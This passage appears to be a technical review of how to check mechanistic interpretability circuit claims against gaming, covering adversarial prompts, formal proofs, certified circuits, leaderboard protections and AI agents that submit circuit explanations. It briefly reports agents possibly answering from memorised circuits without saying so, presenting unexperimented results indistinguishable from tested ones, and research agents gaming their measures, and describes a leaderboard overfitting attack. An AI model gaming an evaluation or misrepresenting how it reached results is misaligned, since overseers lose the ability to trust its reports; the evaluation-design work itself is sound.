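Most gates average a score over prompts, so a circuit can pass while failing on some of them. Suppose a gate accepts any circuit whose KL divergence from the full model averages at most 0.5. A circuit with a divergence of 0.1 on 95% of prompts and 8 on the other 5% averages 0.495 and passes. If the model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of 8 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.03%.

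The threshold does limit how many prompts can fail badly. KL divergence can't be negative, so if the average is 0.5, at most 0.5/8 of the prompts (6.25%) can have a divergence of 8 or more. An average logit difference sets no such limit, because high values on some prompts can offset failures on others.

### Ordinary prompts on which published circuits fail

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran what appears to be the first systematic search for such failures. They measured the KL divergence of the published circuits for indirect objects, Greater-Than and Python documentation under resample ablation, for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts. The main test paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs per task. In another test, the corrupted prompt had to match the clean one in irrelevant details, such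 as the place and the object, as it did when researchers first found these circuits.

| KL divergence | Indirect objects | Greater-Than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair: average | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Any pair: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Any pair: highest | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |
| Matched pairs: average | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
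| Matched pairs: highest | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |

The matched prompts on which the circuits failed look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and Jacob "gave a necklace to" somebody. The model answers "Stephen", but the circuit answers "Jacob" with high confidence. The circuit named the giver in all ten worst matched cases that the paper lists. All ten also mention the recipient first, the order for which Miller and colleagues had found lower scores. On the documentation task, the circuit typically erred by repeating a parameter that the text had already described. The Greater-Than circuit did well, giving a valid year as its top answer even in its ten worst matched cases.

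The results for arbitrary pairs are harder to interpret. The average for indirect objects is 5.15, so the circuit does badly on typical pairs, not just rare ones. In eight of the ten worst cases its top answer was "them", which would be a natural way to continue the corrupted prompt, in which two people go somewhere and a third person gives something away. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend mixing the prompts by pointing out that the published mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object. But Wang and colleagues only claimed to explain how the model chooses between two names, and their mean ablation preserved the information that a name comes next.

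A large divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer, either. The highest divergence for Greater-Than came from "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", paired with a prompt whose year ended in 01. The circuit and the model both predicted "95". Only five endings are valid after 94, but almost all are valid after 01, so information from the corrupted prompt does the most harm in such cases. A gate that required a divergence below 5 on every pair would reject this circuit.

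The indirect object circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Other objects caused failures too, including a basketball in four of the ten worst arbitrary pairs. The evidence is stronger for a general effect of the object on parts outside the circuit than for a specific effect of romance, since Zhang and colleagues later traced some of the model's own errors to heads outside the circuit that carry information about the object.

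For a gate, a high percentile is a steadier measure than the single worst prompt, which tends to get worse as the organiser tries more prompts. The paper also calculates that with 1,049 independent prompts, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The calculation is simpler if the organiser only records whether the circuit fails. A circuit that fails on 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts in a row (0.99^299). Passing all 299 is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, provided the contributor never had access to those prompts.

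Later work gives another reason not to rely on single prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that a small circuit may compute a very different function from the model's and happen to agree with it on one input. Adding edges can then bring the circuit closer to the model overall but further from it on that input. *Query Circuits*, which looks for circuits that explain a single answer, found normalised faithfulness too unstable for this purpose on general exam questions and proposed a different score.

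### Proofs over a range of inputs

No sample can rule out failures on inputs outside it. For small image classifiers, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that a computer can prove faithful over a continuous range of images. Around an image x, they require

|f_C(z) − f_M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

Here f_M(z) and f_C(z) are the logits that the full model and the circuit give to the correct class, and "within ε" means that no pixel value differs by more than ε.

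The check uses a copy of the network with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The original and the copy receive the same input and together form one larger network that outputs both sets of logits. A verifier, which is a program that calculates bounds on the gap between the logits over the whole range, then splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. It either proves that the gap never exceeds δ, finds an input for which it does, or runs out of time.

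Joining the networks can give a tighter bound on the gap between their outputs. Suppose the model outputs 2z + 0.1 and the circuit outputs 2z, with z between 0 and 1. Bounding them separately puts the model's output between 0.1 and 2.1 and the circuit's between 0 and 2, which allows a gap as large as 2.1. But both networks receive the same z, so the gap is always 0.1.

The same method can cover a range of replacement activations. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, while a full copy of the network runs on any image z within ε of x and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. A proof then covers every resample ablation that uses such an image, instead of only the few that a researcher tries.

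The table compares this with an ordinary search that tests faithfulness only on sampled images. The third column gives the share of circuits from the ordinary search that the verifier found faithful over the whole input range. The last two columns give the average time to find one proved circuit.

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuits that held | Time, range of inputs | Time, range of replacements |
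|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28% | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 47% | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 10% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

(The paper also lists 31 neurons for the digit network, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.) The ordinary search took less than a second. All the proved circuits necessarily held, because the search removed a part only if the verifier could still prove the condition without it. They were slightly larger than the ordinary circuits for a range of inputs, averaging 15.8 neurons for digits instead of 12.6.

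These networks are tiny, and each circuit covers only inputs near three images. Text is harder to handle because there are no intermediate inputs between one word and another. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this by covering the whole region between the numerical representations of a word's synonyms. They use a verifier to bound how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can deviate from the GPT-2 layers they stand in for. The gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. A search for bad inputs also found larger gaps in later layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the increase.

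Their guarantees apply to one layer at a time. Verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model, so the researchers built the range for each layer from activations they observed there. More training reduced one autoencoder's bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words.

### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

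*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, about the prompts or images used to find a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example in the dataset at random with probability p, run an existing search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component that appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits is certified as in. One that is missing from more than τ is certified as out, and the method leaves everything in between out of the final circuit. For up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, where

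r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments usually use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. Replacing one example can change the result in at most 40% of the random subsets, because the other 60% don't contain it. A component that appeared in 96% of the circuits must therefore still appear in at least 56%. With two replacements, only 36% of the subsets omit both examples, so the component could lose its majority.

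The formula guarantees only that the majority stays on the same side. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified decision itself cannot change, but by their own rule, a component at 56% would no longer be certified, because 56% is below τ.

Covering more edits requires deleting more data. For the largest r in the paper, 59, the method deletes about 99% of the examples each time. It reuses calculations, so it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

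Leaving out unstable components also made the circuits smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every test prompt correctly with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. A search that ignored the data and always returned the same circuit would pass every stability test. Ladner and Althoff give a similar example, a stand-in for a layer in which the same harmless features are active whatever the model is doing. Deleting examples also can't expose a flaw that all the prompts share, such as an answer that is always the fifth token.

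The image results show how far a certified circuit can be from the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full model classified 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%. The researchers present this as good generalisation, but the circuits are poor accounts of the model because they must disagree with it on at least 87% of the photographs. The test is also easy to pass. Each circuit is built for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%.

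### Proofs of accuracy built from an explanation

A proof can also test the explanation itself. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the model on every input would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that takes a lot of computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof of nearly the same accuracy.

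The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers with a single attention head to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the signal that bypasses the head contribute very little. To turn this account into a proof, the researchers set whatever it leaves unexplained to the values that do the most damage, which they call pessimal ablation.

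| Proof | Accuracy proved | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Run a reduced set of inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a simpler bound on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The loss of accuracy comes from errors that cancel in the model but not in the proof. Suppose one part of the model adds y to the right answer's logit and another adds −y, where y is either 1 or −1, so the two always cancel. A proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for −1 from both, a loss of 2 that can never happen. Checking both parts for the same y would avoid this, but tracking everything the parts share makes a proof long. The researchers recovered some of the loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before bounding them, which accounts for the difference between the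 last two rows.

Small errors also add up faster in a proof than in practice. If 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.1 at random, the total is typically about 1, but a proof that uses no information about how they combine must allow for 10. In these transformers, one simple pattern described the attention scores very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each underlying matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

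This strictness means that contributors get no credit for mistakes that offset each other, as they can in causal scrubbing, unless they can show why the mistakes offset. It also means that a largely correct explanation may prove very little. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of small networks trained on an algebra task, and argued that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

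Scaling up is difficult because errors grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. The bound on the error after layer l is

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_{l−1} + t_l

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and t_l is the new error it adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve. With current crosscoders, the paper obtains a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, even though the models are small.

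### What a contributor can still choose

A proof can settle whether a condition holds, but someone has to choose the condition, and the range of inputs is the easiest part to adjust. On handwritten digits, proved circuits averaged 14.5 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.005 and 28.75 when it could change by 0.05. A contributor could get a small circuit accepted by choosing a range so narrow that the proof shows little more than a test on the original images would.

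The tolerance has a similar effect. Allowing a gap of 3 logits instead of 0.5 reduced the average digit circuit from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. For traffic signs, Hadad and colleagues allowed a gap of 5, enough to change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. The tolerance can also reverse which of two models has the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared circuits for identifying indirect objects in an ordinary model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. At 70% faithfulness the ordinary model needed fewer edges, but at 90% it needed 4,000 and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. The paper treats nothing below 85% faithfulness as a real circuit.

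Contributors also benefit from choosing which behaviour to prove. Hadad and colleagues' main condition covers only the logit of the right class, so a circuit could satisfy it and still rank another class higher. When they required every logit to stay within 4, the average digit circuit grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.1. In one run of a related experiment, the condition was so easy to meet that the method returned a circuit with no components, and the researchers excluded this result. A proof of average accuracy leaves a different gap, because a model with a proved accuracy of 95% may still fail on 5% of inputs.

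A contributor who can't prove anything about a small circuit may be able to pass with a larger one. The digit circuit with 28.75 neurons contains about 85% of the network, so it hardly simplifies anything. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the ranges of inputs and replacements, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This helps a search, because removing components one at a time then ends in a circuit from which nothing more can be removed without making it unfaithful. But it also lets contributors add unnecessary components without making a faithful circuit fail, and the full model always passes. A gate therefore needs a limit on circuit size. A gate that uses compact proofs needs a limit on proof length, because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without explaining anything.

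An organiser can fix the range, tolerance, behaviour and size limit before anyone submits a claim, but also needs a rule for checks that time out. When Hadad and colleagues tested ordinary circuits for photographs over a range of replacement activations, 31% of the checks timed out, and they excluded these from their figures. If a gate accepted every claim that the verifier failed to refute, contributors would have a reason to submit circuits that are hard to verify.

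## Combined checks, and AI agents that submit claims

Few circuit claims come with a proof, so an organiser usually has to combine several fallible checks. The contributors may also be programs. Some search for circuits that optimise the gate's own score, while others are language-model agents that run experiments and describe what each component does.

### A search with the score in its reward

In MechRL, Khadka trained a policy, a network that chooses which edges to cut next, on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. For each behaviour, the policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it cuts up to 30 edges, cuts every edge out of one component, or stops. Its reward is the change in

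Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness based on KL divergence, and the target τ is the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together.

The formula penalizes low faithfulness but sets no strict minimum. Cutting an edge adds 1/3000 to the reward, and each 0.01 of faithfulness below the target subtracts 0.05, so the policy increases its reward whenever it can cut more than 150 edges for a 0.01 loss of faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, the 3,000 edges have a faithfulness of 0.97. After some extra training on that task, the policy returned a circuit with 440 edges and a faithfulness of 0.94. The cuts added about 0.85 to the reward, and the lost faithfulness subtracted about 0.17.

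Khadka ran the policy sixteen times on each behaviour, kept the circuit with the highest faithfulness score, f, and reported that same score, measured on the same twenty pairs of prompts. If the sixteen circuits were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.8 standard deviations of noise above the true value. The policy has more than sixteen chances to benefit from luck, because it receives f after every cut, roughly 2,500 times per behaviour.

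To check that the circuits weren't artefacts of the reward, Khadka ran three controls on seven behaviours outside the training set:

- Recovery: for the six behaviours with published circuits, the policy's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named.
- Necessity: removing the circuit from the full model left a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04.
- Specificity: random circuits with the same number of edges scored 0.00.

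The recovery control is weaker than it looks. Each attention head is an endpoint of about 1.3% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the smallest of these circuits has 480 edges. A set of 480 edges drawn at random from the whole graph would touch any given head about 99.8% of the time. If one edge is enough for a head to count as recovered, random circuits would recover the named heads about as well as the policy did. Khadka could check this by running the recovery control on the random circuits too.

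The necessity control can't detect surplus parts, and a circuit may pass it just by including the first MLP. The specificity control shows only that some circuits of the same size fail. Surplus parts are a real concern because, on nine of ten behaviours, ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.9 with fewer edges than the policy kept. For gendered pronouns, ACDC needed 67 edges and the policy kept 390, although the policy's circuit was also more faithful (0.99 against 0.94). Khadka's program doesn't label components, so none of the controls tests an explanation.

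### Grading agents against published answers

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built runs several rounds of experiments on each component and then writes an explanation of what the component does. A second model, GPT-5, matches that explanation to one of the roles in the published analysis. Each published analysis lists only two to seven roles, so a vague explanation may still match the right one.

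By this measure, the agent came fairly close to the human experts on six tasks. A one-shot baseline, in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once, also came fairly close. The agent's score did not include any credit for testing its ideas on new prompts.

Memorisation may also have helped the agent. Its underlying model could list the heads in the indirect object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and its answers still contained mistakes, so an organiser can't treat silence or mistakes as a sign that a model is working from evidence. Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory by blending the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the blend, then fell substantially, so the agent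 was using the evidence to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect memory, or the real pattern could still have been visible.

The published answers contain errors too. In a LLaMA-7B circuit that tracks which object is in which box, researchers had labelled 40 attention heads as fetching the right object. On 500 examples, several of those heads didn't consistently do this. An agent graded against the published labels would have lost marks for describing those heads correctly.

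Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights that decide where each head attends, then separately the weights that decide what it copies, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

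s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Averaged over heads, published groups scored 0.02 to 0.21 on the five tasks tested, random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged −0.13 to 0.07. The test can therefore separate sensible groupings from random ones, but even the published groups score so low that a pass mark would be hard to set. A contributor could also run the agent several times and submit only the best result. On the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups. Because the score depends only on which heads are grouped together, a contributor could give every group the wrong name and still pass.

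### Agents and circuits with known roles

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the agents' reliance on memory by using 84 InterpBench models, whose components have known roles. They left out the two models of the indirect object task because agents might remember its circuit.

Their agent, HyVE, observes a component and proposes a hypothesis about its role. Before testing the hypothesis, it writes down which result would support it and which would refute it. If the hypothesis is refuted, HyVE proposes another, up to three in all. Two language models graded each description, and the researchers kept the lower grade. People rated how well the test plans could settle the hypotheses, from 0 to 2.

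| Model running the agent | Right category of role | Description quality (0–1) | Code that ran | Test plans (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.71 |

Always guessing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

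The most important comparison for a gate is with Claude Code, a general coding agent. Khan and colleagues gave it the same Claude model and materials as HyVE, but not HyVE's fixed steps. On 31 tasks, both agents worked out what the circuit did 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A reader couldn't have told from the final answers which ones rested on an experiment. An organiser can require contributors to submit their intervention code, and can then rerun it.

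Good results on small artificial models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues also had AI models describe a ten-component circuit for addition in Llama-3-8B. Claude described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six, but Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, described only one correctly. It often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it.

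### Several scores at once

A common proposal is to require several scores. CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, computes six:

- Patching: faithfulness under resample ablation.
- Ablation: faithfulness under zero or mean ablation.
- Stability: how much circuits from different samples of prompts overlap.
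- Robustness: whether the patching score survives rewording, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompts.
- Baselines: whether the circuit beats random circuits, and circuits made of the parts with the largest weights, at the same size.
- Generalisation: whether the circuit works on a related task.

Seth and colleagues compared six circuit-search methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The last column shows what share of 15 published attention heads appear among each circuit's 15 highest-ranked components.

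| Search method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

A gate that required 0.8 on both scores would accept the circuits from EAP and CD-T, even though CD-T's has none of the published heads among its top components. It would reject the circuit from EAP-GP, which found the most published heads. CD-T's circuit could still be right, since 12 of its top 15 components are MLP layers, which the published circuit never covered, but passing both tests doesn't show that it is.

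The second score can also reject most of the circuits that the first accepts. Across six models and two tasks, every EAP-IG circuit scored at least 0.91 on patching, but only 5 of the 12 reached 0.8 on ablation. Either the patching test accepted several bad circuits or the ablation test rejected several good ones, and the scores alone can't show which.

In a model trained to follow instructions, a circuit for refusing harmful requests scored 0.85 on patching, outperformed random circuits, and kept its score when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. But its ablation score was −2.61, because the isolated circuit favoured complying with the requests. A contributor who could choose which tests to report could omit ablation, and the other three results would make the claim look strong.

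In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in AI agents' scores. Each agent had to find the one sparse-autoencoder feature, out of 131,072, that best represents a concept such as Portuguese text. The researchers scored the chosen feature on texts the agent had not seen. The best agent scored 92.9 for distinguishing the concept from similar text, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For making the model write about the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. A gate that used only the first score would accept features that do little to change what the model writes, while a pass mark of 60 on the second would be above the experts' average.

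### Hidden prompts and limited feedback

Contributors can't fit a claim to prompts they have never seen, which is why MIB keeps a private test set. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a different kind of test. They had an agent write benchmarks that other models would find hard. To check whether the agent was only exploiting weaknesses of the two models it tested against, they also ran a third model, whose results the agent never saw. On one benchmark, the two known models scored 44 and 51 and the hidden one scored 39, so the difficulty wasn't specific to the models the agent knew.

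Hidden prompts gradually lose their value if contributors see a score after every submission. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt (2015), limits what each score reveals. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants predict hidden answers. For a score where higher is better and a step size of 0.05, it works as follows:

1. The first claim scores 0.72. The organiser rounds this to the nearest multiple of 0.05 and displays 0.70.
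2. The second claim scores 0.74. This doesn't beat the displayed score by more than 0.05, so the display stays at 0.70.
3. The third scores 0.77, which does, so the display changes to 0.75.
4. The fourth scores 0.79. The display stays at 0.75, and the contributor can't tell that this claim did better than the third.

A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a full step only about 20 times. That limits the number of different histories of feedback a contributor could see, and so the number of claims that feedback could lead the contributor to try. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true quality of the best claim so far. With k submissions and n test cases, the error is at most of the order of

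(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

An attacker can produce an error on an ordinary leaderboard that grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers. The attacker submits random lists of yes/no answers, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined list appeared far better than chance on the ordinary leaderboard but was right only half the time on fresh answers. The bias stayed small under a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. That version also ranked 1,785 real competition entries almost the same way as the ordinary leaderboard, so it may do little harm to honest contributors.

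The attack is harder with circuits because a circuit's answers follow from its parts, whereas a competition entrant can submit any list of answers. But a program could still submit many random edits to a circuit and keep the edges that appear in the higher-scoring versions.

The Ladder's guarantee also assumes a score within a fixed range, so it covers the share of prompts on which circuit and model agree, but not a faithfulness ratio that can reach 3.48. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows that the guarantee weakens when one person holds several accounts. To guarantee errors of at most 0.1 over 1,000 submissions with 95% probability, Zheng's bound requires about 25,000 prompts for one account and 220,000 for ten. These are worst-case figures, but AI agents can open accounts easily. An organiser could have all contributors share one Ladder per behaviour, so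 that extra accounts bring no extra feedback.

A gate can reveal even less by returning only "pass" or "fail". If a contributor stops at the first pass, every earlier result was "fail", so the contributor could have written the whole list of attempts in advance. The formula for the best of m claims then applies, with m equal to the number of attempts. The organiser still has to limit attempts, and honest contributors can't tell a near miss from a hopeless claim.

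### Registering settings and predictions

If the gate required pre-registration, contributors would have to submit the ablation, unit of analysis, averaging method, scope of the claim and pass mark before anyone ran the hidden test. Only one of the 16 possible scores for the circuit in the earlier example would then count.

If contributors make the choices, registration removes only part of the advantage. They can try all 16 combinations on public prompts and register the best, which would probably still have an advantage on the hidden ones. The organiser therefore has to set a default and ask contributors to justify any departure from it. Some correct claims will fail under the default, as the sports circuit did under resample ablation. The organiser should also publish failed registrations, because otherwise a contributor can register twenty claims and mention only the one that passed.

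A registered claim can make a label testable by including a prediction about a particular patch. For example, the contributor might predict that copying a head's output from another prompt will make the model output the giver's name. But registering a prediction doesn't help if it would come true even when the claim is false. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words. The agent tested this by disabling parts of the MLP and checking for a drop in performance, which would happen whether or not the MLP combined anything.

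### Rewarding reviewers who refute claims

Reviewers can catch faults that no score measures. In Li and colleagues' experiments, language-model judges examined the benchmarks as well as the scores. They found answers leaked in supporting files, and a cited book chapter whose saved copy was only a university home page. But Li and colleagues report that current research agents aren't good enough at finding where a piece of work games its measure, so an organiser who relies on AI reviewers should expect them to miss some cases.

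One way to motivate reviewers is to pay them for each accepted claim they refute. Suppose a share p of accepted claims is wrong, a reviewer detects a wrong claim with probability d, and a review costs c. Reviewing pays only if the reward r satisfies

r > c / (p · d)

If half of the accepted claims are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, the reward for each catch has to exceed 4 times the cost of a review for reviewing to be worthwhile. If only 9% are wrong, it has to exceed 22 times the cost. Reviewers therefore lose interest as the gate improves, unless the reward rises or the organiser plants wrong claims for them to find.

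Refutations also need a standard, because a reviewer who can try any number of prompts will eventually find one on which a good circuit fails. The organiser could require reviewers to name the prompts or the patch in advance, explain why the claim predicts a particular result, and show that the prediction fails on a fresh sample. These rules are proposals based on reasoning about incentives, and none of the experiments above tested them.

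### Which checks catch which loopholes

In the table, "experiment" means researchers have used the check, or something close to it, to expose or limit the problem. "Argument" means the case is based on reasoning or calculation.

| Loophole | Check | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck over many attempts | One score on fresh hidden prompts | New prompts for each round | Argument |
| Adjusting a claim to feedback | Ladder or pass/fail answers | Contributors learn less from near misses | Experiment for the Ladder, in prediction contests; argument for pass/fail |
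| Choosing a favourable ablation | Settings fixed in advance | Rejects right claims that suit another setting | Argument |
| Fitting one wording | Hidden prompts with new wordings | People have to write them, and the model may treat wordings differently | Experiment |
| Mistakes that offset each other on average | Agreement prompt by prompt, including on the model's errors | Works only if the model makes enough errors | Experiment |
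| Cancellation in causal scrubbing | Comparing the loss on each input | Penalises harmless noise | Experiment, on hand-built programs |
| Outsized effect of a learned direction | Comparison with patching the whole state | Up to five patched runs per test pair | Experiment |
| Alignment map that does the computing | The same kind of map on an untrained network | A second round of training | Experiment |
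| Missing backup parts | Removing the same parts from circuit and model | Many runs, which may still miss the revealing set | Experiment |
| Surplus parts | Size limit and minimality test | Rejects mechanisms spread over many parts | Experiment for minimality; argument for the limit |
| Failures on rare prompts | A high percentile over many prompts, or a proof | Many runs; proofs are practical only for tiny networks | Experiment |
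| Wrong labels | A registered prediction about a patch | Someone has to design a test for each claim | Argument |
| Remembered answers | Tasks with no published circuit | Known roles exist mainly in small artificial models | Argument |

Wrong labels are the most serious gap, because most of the other checks would give the same result whatever the contributor called the parts.

### Whether more scores help

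Adding more scores helps when wrong claims fail them for different reasons. It helps less when the tests behind them share a flaw, such as replacing activations outside the circuit with unnatural values.

The table extends the earlier example of 100 right and 900 wrong submissions. In this version, half of the wrong claims that pass once exploit such a flaw and so pass every time, and errors on all other claims are independent.

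| Number of tests | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 2 | 90 | 47 | 34% |
| 3 | 86 | 45 | 34% |
| 6 | 74 | 45 | 38% |

Tests after the second reject almost no additional wrong claims but keep rejecting correct ones, so the claims accepted after six tests are less reliable than those accepted after two.

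A search program makes this worse, because it can optimise for every score it is given. Khadka's reward would need only one more penalty term for each new threshold. An extra score makes the search harder if a wrong claim can't easily satisfy it together with the others. For example, a check could require a circuit to match the model's errors as well as its right answers. A circuit that always favours the right name would fail on the errors, and one that always favours the wrong name would fail on the right answers. Patching and ablation scores differ less from each other, because both come from running a circuit in an artificial setting.

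A strict gate may also reject some kinds of correct claim more often than others. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a pool of about 16,000 edges. On recalling a country's capital, the best of the ACDC settings tested reached a faithfulness of only 0.72. A gate that required a small circuit and a score of 0.9 would tend to favour claims about behaviours that depend on a few components over claims about behaviours spread through the network. Someone who read only the accepted results could conclude that the model is simpler than it is. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing rejected claims with their scores and the test each one failed.
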